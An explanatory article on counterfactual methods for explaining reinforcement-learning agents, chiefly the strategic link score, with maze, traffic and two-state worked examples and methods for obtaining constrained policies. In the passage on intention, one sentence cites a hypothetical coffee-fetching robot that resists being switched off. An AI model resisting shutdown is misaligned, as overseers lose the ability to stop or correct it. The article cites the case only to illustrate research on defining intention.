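# Measuring how an agent's earlier decisions depend on its later ones: counterfactual methods for explaining reinforcement learning

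## What does it mean for an agent to make one decision for the sake of a later one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible over time. The agent often gives up reward now because of what it will do later. This makes its behaviour hard to follow, because the reason for an action may lie many steps after it. Counterfactual methods look for such reasons by changing something in the agent's world, such as whether a later step is available, and checking whether the agent would still have acted as it did.

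Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate such a dependence with a small maze. The agent has to reach a target cell, and the obvious path there is long and winding. A key slightly off that path opens a door to a shortcut. A good agent leaves the path, picks up the key, goes through the door and saves more time than it lost. If someone blocks the door before the agent sets out, and the agent knows this, a good agent stays on the path, because fetching the key would take as much time as before and save none.

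In this story, fetching the key is the *set-up decision* and going through the door is the *pay-off decision*. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez turned the comparison between the two mazes into a number, the strategic link score. Hüyük, Raedler and colleagues later applied the score to chess and to simulated healthcare and crisis negotiation in *Strategically-Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

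Suppose the winding path takes 20 steps, the detour for the key adds 4, and going through the door saves 10. An agent that fetches the key and uses the door arrives after 14 steps. If the door is blocked, fetching the key makes the trip 24 steps instead of 20.

### States, rewards, policies and planners

A *state* is a description of the agent's situation that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. In the maze, it consists of the cell where the agent stands and whether it holds the key. The key matters because the agent can get through the door only if it holds it. The *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. A *decision* is a state together with the action taken in it. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state for every state and action. In this maze, taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

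The *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez set it at −1 for every step on which the agent has not reached the target, so longer routes are worse. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that 1/(1−γ) serves as the effective horizon of the problem. The maze agent's discount factor is 0.99, so its effective horizon is 100 steps.

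A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Two quantities measure how good a policy is. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows the policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. At the fork, under the invented lengths, turning off for the key has a value of about −13.1 and staying on the path has one of about −18.2. If the door is blocked, the value of turning off drops to −21.4. The first step gives a reward of −1 in either direction, so the whole difference between the two actions' values comes from what the agent does afterwards.

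The discount factor determines how much of that difference remains in the values at the fork. At a discount factor of 0.5, the effective horizon is 2 steps, both open routes are worth almost exactly −2, and the gap between them shrinks to about 0.0001. An agent this short-sighted has almost no reason to fetch the key, even though the key still opens the door and saves it 6 steps.

The last basic concept is the *planner*, which is anything that produces a policy for a given environment. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez define it only by its input and output, so it can be an algorithm or a crowd of drivers whose separate choices determine how traffic divides at a junction. A planner determines not only what the agent does in one maze, as a policy does, but also what it would have done in a different maze.

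### Policies that keep some randomness

Every problem of this kind has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Dependence is hard to measure finely with such a policy, because the agent either fetches the key or does not, and a tiny change in the length of a corridor can switch it from one to the other. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez therefore used soft-optimal policies, which favour better actions but give the others some probability too.

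Their method, soft value iteration, comes from Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. The agent receives a bonus for the entropy of its policy, which is a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. A number called the temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. For a finite set of actions the value of a state becomes

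$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the expectation runs over the states that may follow. The soft-optimal policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The equations for V and Q depend on each other, so the algorithm starts from a guess and applies them in turn until the values stop changing. As the temperature falls towards zero, the first formula becomes an ordinary maximum over the actions, and the agent takes the best one. The policy approaches a uniform random choice as the temperature rises. Chi and colleagues note that one can read the formula as a description of "bounded rationality", where a decision-maker usually but not always finds the best option.

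If the turn at the fork is the only random choice in the maze, the agent goes for the key with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 5. If the door is blocked in advance, the probability falls to 0.34. At a temperature of 0.01, which Hüyük and Doshi-Velez chose for their mazes, the two probabilities are effectively 1 and 0. The agent also loses little reward at this temperature. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, a general bound from Chi and colleagues implies that the soft-optimal policy loses at most about 1.4 units compared with the best possible policy. At the same temperature, the short-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the key barely more than half the time, because a gap of 0.0001 is too small to affect its choice much.

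### Explaining an action, a policy or a plan

Many agents store their policy in a neural network with so many parameters that nobody can tell from them why the agent chooses one action over another. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) use the common term *black box* for such a model in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Some explanation methods need access to the network's internals, while others treat the agent as a black box and rely on its observed behaviour or on a simpler model that imitates it.

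Researchers have not agreed on how to classify these methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and groups them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez classify them differently, treating the planning behind a policy as a separate thing to explain. Their classification is more useful here because the agent's purpose in fetching the key is part of its planning.

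A saliency map explains a single action by highlighting the parts of the state that contributed most to the agent's choice. For the maze agent at the fork, it might highlight the fact that the agent does not yet hold the key. That would be correct, but an observer would still not know what the key is for. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that feature attribution in general can identify what influenced an action but leaves unclear how the action serves the agent's long-term objective.

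Researchers already use counterfactuals to explain single actions. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. In explainable AI, the word usually refers to a change in a model's input. For example, when a bank's system turns down a loan application, the applicant wants to know which entries on the form would have had to differ for the loan to be approved. In the maze, the equivalent claim is that the agent would have headed straight for the door if it had already held the key. This changes the state but not the policy. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the definition is too narrow for reinforcement learning, where an action may also depend on the agent's goals and plans.

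Explanations of a whole policy describe more of the agent's behaviour. Some methods select a few typical or important stretches of behaviour and show them to the user. Others train a decision tree, a readable chain of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the network. A summary of the maze agent would show it walking to the key and then through the door. Most viewers would conclude that it fetched the key in order to use the door. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on their own idea of why anyone picks up a key, because the summary doesn't show why the agent did.

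To see why, suppose a second agent receives a reward of 6 for picking up the key, whatever it does with the key afterwards. It takes exactly the same route as the first agent, so we can't tell the two apart from a recording of that route. If we then block the door, the first agent stays on the winding path, but the second still goes for the key, because the reward raises the value of the detour from −21.4 to roughly −15.5, which is better than the −18.2 of the direct path. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez construct a starker case, in which two planners produce exactly the same policy but only one of them takes the first action for the sake of the second.

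The two maze agents therefore differ in the policy that each one's planner would have produced for a maze with a blocked door. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez call this a counterfactual policy, in contrast to the counterfactual states of the loan example. Other work on planning connects an agent's actions to parts of its reward or to its chances of success. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's method connects one action to another, and it needs only a planner that can be restricted, even one without a reward function.

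### Making a decision possible and being chosen for it

The key opens the door because of the maze's transition dynamics, so it does so for every agent, including one that wanders at random and steps on the key by accident. Whether an agent fetched the key because of the door depends on its planner. The agent with the extra reward opens the door with the key and goes through, but it didn't fetch the key because of the door, since it would have fetched it anyway.

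An agent can also make one decision for the sake of a later one that was already possible without it. For example, an agent whose outdated map shows an open door as locked may fetch the key to get through the door, even though it could get through without the key. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) therefore let an agent's intentions depend on its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

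Their work belongs to a line of research that defines intention using counterfactuals. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues ask what the agent would do if another action were guaranteed to bring about the outcome as well. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect. The same test applies to the intermediate steps of a plan. A robot that resists being switched off while fetching coffee does so intentionally,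 because it would not resist if it were certain to stay on.

Guaranteeing an outcome and taking away a later decision are different experiments. In the maze, the first would mean leaving the door open whether or not the agent has the key, and the second would mean blocking the door completely. Either change makes the key useless, so an agent that wanted it only for the door would change course. Both experiments can give the wrong answer when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. Halpern describes a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead and would have done it for either of them alone. Applied to each victim separately, the simple test implies that he intended to kill neither, because he would still have planted the bomb to kill the other. The same problem arises when a key fits two doors and either one alone is worth the detour.

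*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would have followed a different policy had its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not have been larger if the pipe had been wider, so its effect on the water is incidental. By this standard, most trained reinforcement learning policies are not agents on their own, because they no longer change once training ends. The part that would have responded to a different world is the training process. The paper therefore distinguishes changes made before a policy is selected from changes made after.

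The maze experiment is informative only if the agent can take the blocked door into account while it can still choose a different route. If someone blocks the door after training, and the policy was not trained with blocked doors, the agent may well walk to the key as usual and then get stuck. That would not show that it was pursuing the key for its own sake.

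## How does the strategic link score measure this dependence?

The strategic link score is the difference between two probabilities of the set-up decision. One comes from the policy that the planner produces for the environment as it is. The other comes from the *constrained policy*, which the same planner produces when it knows that the pay-off decision is unavailable. With (s, a) as the set-up decision and (s̃, ã) as the pay-off decision, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez define the score as

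$$\text{score}\big[(s,a)\to(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big] \;=\; \pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\pi_{C}(a\mid s), \qquad C:\ \pi(\tilde a\mid \tilde s)=0,$$

where π is the original policy and π with the subscript C is the constrained one. For the maze agent at a temperature of 5, the score from fetching the key to going through the door is 0.73 − 0.34 = 0.39. At a temperature of 0.01, it is almost exactly 1.

The constraint rules out only the action ã in the state s̃. The planner can still lead the agent to s̃ and choose another action there, use ã in other states, and change the rest of the policy. The score measures only how the set-up decision changes. The method for obtaining the constrained policy depends on the planner.

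### What values the score can take

Both terms are probabilities, so the score lies between −1 and 1. The original probability of the set-up narrows this range. If that probability is 0.2, it can fall by at most 0.2 or rise by at most 0.8, so every score for that set-up lies between −0.8 and 0.2.

This cap matters when several actions are equally good. In one of Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's test environments, an agent can make five preparations in any order before it sets off. If all five are worthwhile, the soft-optimal policy gives each a probability of 1/5 at the start, so a score of 0.2 means that the agent has dropped a preparation completely. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez therefore treated two preparations as linked if their score was above 0.1, half the maximum. For a decision that the agent was certain to make, a score of 0.2 would mean that it still makes the decision four times out of five.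 Dividing each score by the original probability makes the two cases comparable, giving 1 for the preparation and 0.2 for the other decision.

When the set-up and the pay-off are the same decision, the constraint makes the second probability 0, so the score equals the original probability, which is the highest value it can have. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez describe this as a score of one, which is exact only if the planner makes the decision with certainty. A decision with an original probability of 0.6 has a score of 0.6 with itself. These scores follow from the definition alone and give no information about planning.

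A score of 0 means that removing the pay-off decision leaves the probability of the set-up unchanged. An optimal planner with a single best route always produces a score of 0 when it loses an option off that route, because the route is still open and still the best.

A negative score means that the set-up becomes more likely when the pay-off decision is removed. In the maze, the probability of staying on the winding path is 0.27 when the door is open and 0.66 when it is blocked, so the score is −0.39. Fetching the key has the opposite score. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 under both policies, so their scores towards the same pay-off add up to 0.

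Some negative scores have a less obvious cause. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez closed the far end of a main road in a traffic simulation and found that more drivers than before chose the main road at its first junction. When the road was fully open, so many drivers used it that others avoided it. The closure forced traffic off the main road further along, which reduced congestion, so fewer drivers had a reason to avoid the road at the start.

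### Two planners with the same policy

The smallest example in Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's paper has two states, S₁ and S₂, and two actions, A₁ and A₂. The agent starts in S₁ and acts twice, and rewards are not discounted. In S₁, A₁ keeps the agent there and A₂ takes it to S₂.

The example comes with two reward functions. Under what one could call delayed rewards, A₁ earns 1 in either state, while A₂ earns only 0.5 in S₁ but 2.5 in S₂. Under equal rewards, A₁ earns 1 and A₂ earns 1.5, whatever the state. The agent can act in four ways:

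| Actions | Total under delayed rewards | Total under equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, then A₁ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A₁, then A₂ | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| A₂, then A₁ | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| A₂, then A₂ | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |

Taking A₂ twice is best under both reward functions. The two optimal planners therefore produce the same policy.

Suppose that A₂ is unavailable in S₂, which removes the last row of the table. Under delayed rewards, moving to S₂ now yields 1.5, while staying in S₁ and taking A₁ twice yields 2. The planner switches to A₁ at the first step, so the probability of A₂ there drops from 1 to 0 and the score is 1. Under equal rewards, moving to S₂ still yields 2.5, while taking A₁ twice yields 2. The planner keeps A₂ at the first step, so the score is 0.

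The immediate rewards in S₁ explain the difference. Under delayed rewards, A₂ earns 0.5 less than A₁ at the first step, and the agent can make up the loss only by taking A₂ again in S₂. Under equal rewards, A₂ is already the better action at the first step, so the reason for choosing it doesn't depend on a later decision.

The score can also change when the two decisions swap roles. Under delayed rewards, the score for how far A₂ in S₂ depends on A₂ in S₁ is 0. A planner that works backwards from the end chooses its action in S₂ by considering only what can happen from there on. If A₂ were unavailable in S₁, the agent would never reach S₂, but the plan for S₂ would still be to take A₂. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez therefore treat the earlier decision in a pair as the set-up and the later one as the pay-off when they search a route for links.

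### Agents that know how much time is left

The score of 0 under equal rewards relies on Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's definition of a policy as a fixed map from states to probabilities of actions. An agent with a fixed action for S₁ can't take A₁ there at the first step and A₂ there at the second. An agent that keeps track of time can, and it earns 2.5 that way, the same as by taking A₂ and then A₁. Once A₂ is unavailable in S₂, these two plans tie for best, so the score depends on how the constrained planner breaks ties. If it picks each plan half the time, the score is 0.5.

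Agents with a fixed deadline often do better if they take the remaining time into account. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give an example in which an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, but each further step in the trap gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, but an agent can't learn to do this reliably without knowing the time. They solve this by including the remaining time in the state. In the two-state example, taking A₂ in S₁ with two steps left would then be a different decision from taking it with one step left, and each would have its own score.

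The difficulty comes from the deadline. As *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) notes in an appendix on planning, optimal policies may depend on time over a finite horizon, but not over an infinite one if the environment's probabilities and rewards stay the same. Discounting also helps, because with any discount factor below 1 it is better to collect the 1.5 before the 1. The tie then disappears, and an optimal planner again has a score of 0.

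However, a soft-optimal planner does not reliably choose an action that is only slightly better. With the maze settings, a discount factor of 0.99 and a temperature of 0.01, taking A₂ first is better by only 0.005. The constrained planner then takes A₂ first with a probability of 0.62, which makes the score about 0.38. An agent whose actions can depend on the time step may have a sizeable score where the fixed-map version of the same problem has none.

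### The effect of temperature

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez worked out the two-state example only for optimal planners. The numbers below come from a new calculation for a soft-optimal planner that may act differently at each step, again without discounting. The calculation uses the inverse temperature β = 1/α, so a planner with a high β nearly always picks the best action.

In a problem like this, where actions have certain outcomes, a soft-optimal planner in effect chooses among complete routes. Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, derive policies of this kind by giving each route a weight that grows exponentially with its total reward. If all routes have the same length, a route with total reward R has weight exp(βR). The probability of an action is the combined weight of the routes that begin with it, divided by the weight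 of all routes. For A₂ at the first step under delayed rewards, this gives

$$\pi(A_2\mid S_1)=\frac{e^{1.5\beta}+e^{3\beta}}{e^{2\beta}+2e^{1.5\beta}+e^{3\beta}}, \qquad \pi_C(A_2\mid S_1)=\frac{e^{1.5\beta}}{e^{2\beta}+2e^{1.5\beta}}.$$

The second formula is the first without the term for the route that earned 3. The same method works for equal rewards.

| Inverse temperature β | A₂ first, delayed rewards | A₂ first, delayed rewards, constrained | Score, delayed rewards | Score, equal rewards |
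|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.071 | 0.922 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.274 | 0.400 | 0.239 |
| 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.328 | 0.185 | 0.174 |
| approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

At β = 5, the score under delayed rewards is close to 1, its value for an optimal planner. It falls as the planner becomes more random, which is reasonable because a planner less sensitive to reward is less likely to give up reward now for more later. The scores under equal rewards start lower because of the tie, and approach 0.5 rather than 0 as β grows.

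The score in the last row is harder to accept. As β approaches 0, reward stops influencing the planner, so the planner can't be taking A₂ to get a reward in S₂. Yet the score is 1/6 under both reward functions.

### Why a random planner still has a positive score

The remainder of 1/6 comes from counting routes. If reward has no influence, all four routes are equally likely, and two begin with A₂. Once A₂ is unavailable in S₂, three routes are left and only one begins with A₂, so the probability of A₂ at the first step falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

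Soft planning behaves this way because its entropy bonus covers later steps as well as the current one. A state with two open actions offers a larger bonus than a state with one, so removing any action from S₂ makes the path to S₂ less attractive. Haarnoja and colleagues contrast this with a simpler form of random choice, which spreads its probability over the current actions without trying to reach states where it will have many options. For example, a planner that tossed a fair coin at every step would take A₂ first with probability 1/2 both before and after the constraint, so its score would be 0.

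Rahme and Adams use a small tree to illustrate the preference for having more options. The agent chooses among three branches, which lead to two endpoints worth 1 each, a single endpoint worth 1, and a single endpoint worth 0. At infinite temperature, the branch with two endpoints has a probability of 1/2 and the others have 1/4 each. As the temperature approaches zero, the probabilities become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The planner still favours the branch with two endpoints over the branch with a single endpoint worth 1, although both lead to the same reward.

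At near-zero temperature, removing one of the two endpoints on the favoured branch lowers the probability of taking that branch from 2/3 to 1/2. The score is again 1/6, even though the agent can still earn the maximum reward on that branch. Lowering the temperature therefore removes the remainder only if no best routes are tied. An open room in a maze creates many ties because an agent can cross it by many routes of equal length.

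In a two-step problem with n actions at each step, where every first action leads to a different state, the remainder at pure randomness is 1/n − 1/(n+1). This remainder shrinks as the number of actions grows, from 1/6 for two actions to 1/20 for four.

One way to judge how much of a score is remainder is to remove a later action that the agent has no particular reason to take. Under delayed rewards, A₁ is the worse action in S₂. At β = 5, the score of A₂ at the first step is practically 0 when only A₁ is removed from S₂, and 0.922 when only A₂ is removed. At β = 0.1, the two scores are 0.152 and 0.185. Most of the 0.185 therefore doesn't depend on which action is removed, so it is weak evidence that the agent moves to S₂ in order to take A₂.

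Changing the value formula can remove the remainder too. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a function called mellowmax that averages the exponentials over the actions where soft value iteration adds them up:

$$\text{mm}_{\beta}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta x_i}\right).$$

Mellowmax was designed to make learning more stable, but its average also means that a state isn't worth more just because it has more actions. If we use mellowmax for the values in the two-state example and change nothing else, the score under delayed rewards is 0.86 at β = 5 and 0.24 at β = 1, and it approaches 0 as β does. This works only if n is the number of actions still available. If n includes the forbidden action, with a reward of minus infinity, the full remainder returns.

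### Continuous states and actions

The definition does not work when actions or states vary continuously. Ruling out a single action or state then has practically no effect on any policy, so every score would be about 0. For example, suppose a planner intends to send exactly 0.6 of the traffic at a junction along a main road. If that option is unavailable, the planner can send 0.6001 instead and carry on as before.

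Hüyük and Doshi-Velez therefore rule out a whole region of decisions, made up of a set of states and a set of actions. In their traffic example, the state is one of ten junctions and the action is the share of traffic that stays on the main road. To find out whether the share at the first junction depends on having enough traffic at the tenth, they suggest limiting traffic at the tenth by ruling out every share above some threshold there.

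The choice of threshold affects the result. If a planner intends a share of 0.6 at the tenth junction, a ceiling of 0.7 doesn't affect its plan, a ceiling of 0.59 changes it very little, and a ceiling of 0 closes the road. A score in a continuous problem is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which region was excluded, and Hüyük and Doshi-Velez leave the choice of region to the application.

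If the set-up decision is a continuous action, π(a | s) is usually a probability density, which can be larger than 1, so the difference between two densities can fall outside the range described above. In their traffic experiment, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez instead took the difference between the shares themselves before and after the closure. A share of 0.6 means that a randomly chosen driver at the junction stays on the main road with probability 0.6, so this difference can still be read as a drop in the probability of a decision. In other problems, one could use the probability that the set-up action falls within a region.

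Regions are useful in discrete problems too. In their mazes, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez treated a move from a given cell in a given direction as one decision and ruled it out whichever keys the agent held. If they had ruled out going through a door only when the agent held both keys in a two-key maze, the agent might have left one key behind and gone through anyway.

A region can also remove the ambiguity from the two-state example. If A₂ is unavailable at the second step in both S₁ and S₂, each first action has only one continuation. The score is then exactly 0 at every temperature under equal rewards, and it still approaches 1 as the temperature falls under delayed rewards. However, this changes what the score measures, because the agent can no longer use A₂ at the second step on either path.

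Temperature can distort scores more severely when actions are continuous. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes an agent that picks a number between −1 and 1 twice. A negative first number leads to a good state, where a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −20. A positive first number leads to a bad state, where every second number gives −1. The best plan is to pick a negative number and then one between −0.1 and 0.1. But at a temperature of 1, the soft-optimal policy favours the bad state, because the freedom to choose any number there outweighs the lower reward.

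Zhang and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on this problem. Soft actor-critic, the one with an entropy bonus, learned to make the first number positive, while proximal policy optimization learned to make it negative.

If the narrow band is the pay-off region and a negative first number is the set-up, an ordinary optimal planner has a score of 1, since without the band the good state leads only to a loss of 20. For the soft-optimal planner at a temperature of 1, the calculated probability of a negative first number is only a little over 0.4 even with the band present. The score can't exceed that, although the probability falls almost to zero when the band is removed. At a temperature of 0.1, the calculated score is almost 1.

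Zhang and colleagues also prove that this problem extends beyond their example. For any problem with continuous actions, they can add states that leave the ordinary optimal policy unchanged but give the soft-optimal policy any distribution they like in a chosen state. A soft-optimal planner at one temperature may therefore produce a very different score from an ordinary optimal planner with the same rewards.

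## How can one find out what the agent would have done without the later decision?

The strategic link score compares two policies, and an ordinary training run produces only one of them. The other, the constrained policy, has to come from the same planner, which must account for the later decision being blocked before it chooses the earlier one. If the agent is a trained network, the obvious shortcut is to keep its weights fixed and block the later decision while the agent is running.

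This shortcut gives every such agent a score of 0. A network with fixed weights computes its action probabilities from the current state, and blocking a later door doesn't change the maze agent's state at the fork. The same holds for any two decisions in different states, so a researcher who relied on these scores would conclude that trained networks never plan.

A fixed network may also behave badly once the set of available actions changes, which makes its later behaviour hard to interpret. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents with an *action mask*, a filter that stops an agent from choosing actions that are impossible in its current state. One of their test environments was Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which the agent gathers materials and descends through a dungeon. The strongest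 of their three network designs scored an average of 45.6 with the mask, but −0.9 when they removed the mask after training. The network had never needed to learn which actions were possible because the mask had always filtered out the others.

Some agents can adjust at run time when a later action is blocked. A chess program that searches possible continuations before each move can leave a forbidden move out of its search, although any network that guides the search keeps its old evaluations. A maze agent can adjust if its input includes which doors are blocked and it encountered blocked doors in training. In both cases, the agent receives the information about the block before it makes the earlier decision.

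### Replanning with a known algorithm

Replanning is the simplest solution when the researcher has the planning algorithm, the rewards and the transition dynamics. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez forbid a decision by setting its reward to minus infinity and then run soft value iteration again. The forbidden action's term exp(Q/α) becomes 0 in the formula for the state's value, so the new policy gives the action a probability of 0.

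The planner still needs enough rounds for the loss to affect the earlier decision. Each round of soft value iteration passes information back by one step, so a planner that starts with all values at 0 looks only n steps ahead after n rounds. In the maze with the invented lengths, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent arrives. After 14 rounds, the planner doesn't yet favour the 14-step route through the door over the 20-step winding path, because the first 14 steps give the same total reward on both. From round 15 on, it favours the key if the door is open. If the door is blocked, it takes 21 rounds to favour the winding path over the 24-step detour. A researcher who stopped after 14 rounds would therefore find hardly any link between the two decisions, and the full score of almost 1 appears only from round 21. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez ran 250 rounds for their mazes.

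A finite penalty doesn't have the same effect as minus infinity, because the agent may still choose to go through the door. With a penalty of 5 for going through, the route with the key would total 19, which is still less than the winding path's 20. The agent would still fetch the key, so the score would be almost 0 even though the agent fetches the key only to open the door.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) argues that penalties are also a poor way to teach a learning agent what it can't do. Whether a decision is possible is fixed, and a single attempt can establish it. An agent that is penalized instead mixes the penalty with its other, noisy rewards and needs many attempts to estimate it.

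Their own formal model multiplies the rewards and transition probabilities of a forbidden decision by 0. An agent that attempts the decision moves to an extra state, where it stays and receives no further reward. This works because they assume that rewards are never negative. In the maze, where each step gives a reward of -1, receiving 0 forever would be the best outcome, so the agent would head straight for the forbidden decision. Anyone who uses a masking method for a link score therefore has to check that it suits the rewards.

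### A score for every pair of decisions on a route

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's Algorithm 1 applies replanning to a whole route:

1. Plan the original policy and draw a starting state.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest probability until the agent reaches the target. This gives a route of T decisions.
3. For each pair of decisions on the route, compute the score from the earlier one to the later one.

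In Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's simplest maze, the first two decisions take the agent to the key and the ninth takes it through the door. The algorithm finds a clear link from each of the first two decisions to the ninth. As a check, the researchers also forbade a decision unrelated to the key, and the agent still fetched the key.

A route of T steps has T(T+1)/2 pairs, counting each decision paired with itself, but scoring them all takes only T + 1 plans. The constraint depends only on the pay-off, so one constrained policy for each pay-off gives the scores of all its earlier set-ups, and the original plan is the one extra. For the 14-step route above, 15 plans give 105 scores, and for a route of 100 steps, 101 plans give 5,050.

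A researcher needs only two plans to find out which earlier decisions the agent made for the sake of the door. To find out what the agent fetched the key for, the researcher needs a new plan for every later decision on the route.

In a small maze, each plan takes little computation. A maze of 10 by 10 cells with one key has 200 states, because each cell counts once with the key and once without it. With four actions, that makes 800 decisions. A plan of 250 rounds takes 200,000 updates, and all 15 plans together take 3 million. But each additional key doubles the number of states. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez used a personal computer without a graphics processor, and each of their experiments took less than a couple of hours.

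They also made sure that the agent could still reach the target whichever decision they removed. If it can't, no route is better than another, and the constrained agent moves almost at random. Nearly all earlier decisions then become less likely, so the scores can't show which ones prepared for the removed decision.

### Retraining with the decision masked

For most agents based on neural networks, no algorithm can work out the constrained policy exactly. The planner is then the training process, and the researcher has to train the agent again with the pay-off masked. If z_a(s) is the number that the network computes for action a in state s, the masked policy is

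$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\nu(s,a)\,e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b \nu(s,b)\,e^{z_b(s)}},$$

where ν(s,a) is 1 if the action is available and 0 if it is not. For a link score, the new mask should differ from the original one only at the pay-off decision. A masked action has a probability of 0 and contributes nothing to the updates of the network's weights.

Leaving the action in place but making it useless can change the agent's behaviour elsewhere. Zabounidis and colleagues call this problem valid action suppression. When an action has no use in the states that an agent visits early in training, training lowers the action's probability there. All states share the network's weights, so the probability also falls in states that the agent has not reached yet, including those where it will need the action. For a simplified network with n actions, they prove that the probability in such an unvisited state is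 at most e^(−K)/n, where K grows during training.

The effect was large in their experiments. In Craftax, an agent standing at a staircase initially descended with a probability of 1/43. This probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. Agents trained with masks descended with a probability of roughly 0.5 or more.

Suppressing an action without masking it could create false links between decisions. Suppose a maze has two doors with separate keys, and one action, "open", works at both. A researcher makes "open" useless at the first door, and the agent tries it there repeatedly before reaching the second door. The agent may learn to avoid "open" everywhere. It would then have no reason to fetch the second key, and the score would link fetching that key to opening the first door. A mask prevents this because the forbidden action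 never affects the weights.

Masks used in the original training can also affect the score. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes an agent that stores items in lanes and retrieves them. One mask rules out impossible actions, such as storing an item in a full lane, and others force certain provably optimal actions whenever they are possible. A forced action has a probability of 1 whether or not a later decision is available, so its score towards any pay-off in another state is 0. This zero results from the designer's mask and is not evidence about the agent's plan.

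### Blocking the decision in the world

Nobody can rerun a crowd of drivers from the beginning, so Hüyük and Doshi-Velez closed a simulated road and gave the traffic time to adapt. They had to wait because an agent that has to discover a block behaves as usual at first, which would suggest a score of 0.

Reboul and colleagues study this kind of discovery for agents that learn for certain from each attempt whether a decision is possible. If the door is the only decision in doubt, one failed attempt is enough, since a sensible agent doesn't repeat an attempt it knows will fail. When many decisions may be blocked, the number of failed attempts grows, in the worst case, with the number of independent features that describe the decisions, and the agent can lose the reward of a whole episode with each failure.

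After finding the block, the agent must also find a better route, which can take a long time if it rarely tries anything new. An agent that almost always goes for the key has few chances to learn that the winding path is now better. If the researcher doesn't wait long enough, the link will look weaker than it is.

With continuous actions, where the researcher enforces the constraint can also matter. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study a filter that replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent has to infer its effect from experience. If it is part of the policy, the learning algorithm accounts for it directly when updating the policy. They prove that the best achievable performance is the same in both cases. For one family of algorithms with random policies,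 even the individual training updates are identical.

For algorithms with deterministic policies, the results can depend on where the filter is placed, and either placement can limit what they learn. If the filter caps a road's share of traffic at 0.5, for example, intended shares of 0.7 and 0.9 both become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no indication that it should aim lower. In an example with a simulated quadrotor, neither version reached the best permitted action within 50 updates. A change in the set-up's probability may therefore partly reflect a failure to learn the best constrained policy. A common remedy is to penalise the agent whenever the filter corrects it, but Markgraf and colleagues note that this changes the optimisation goal.

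### Learning algorithms that ignore the constraint

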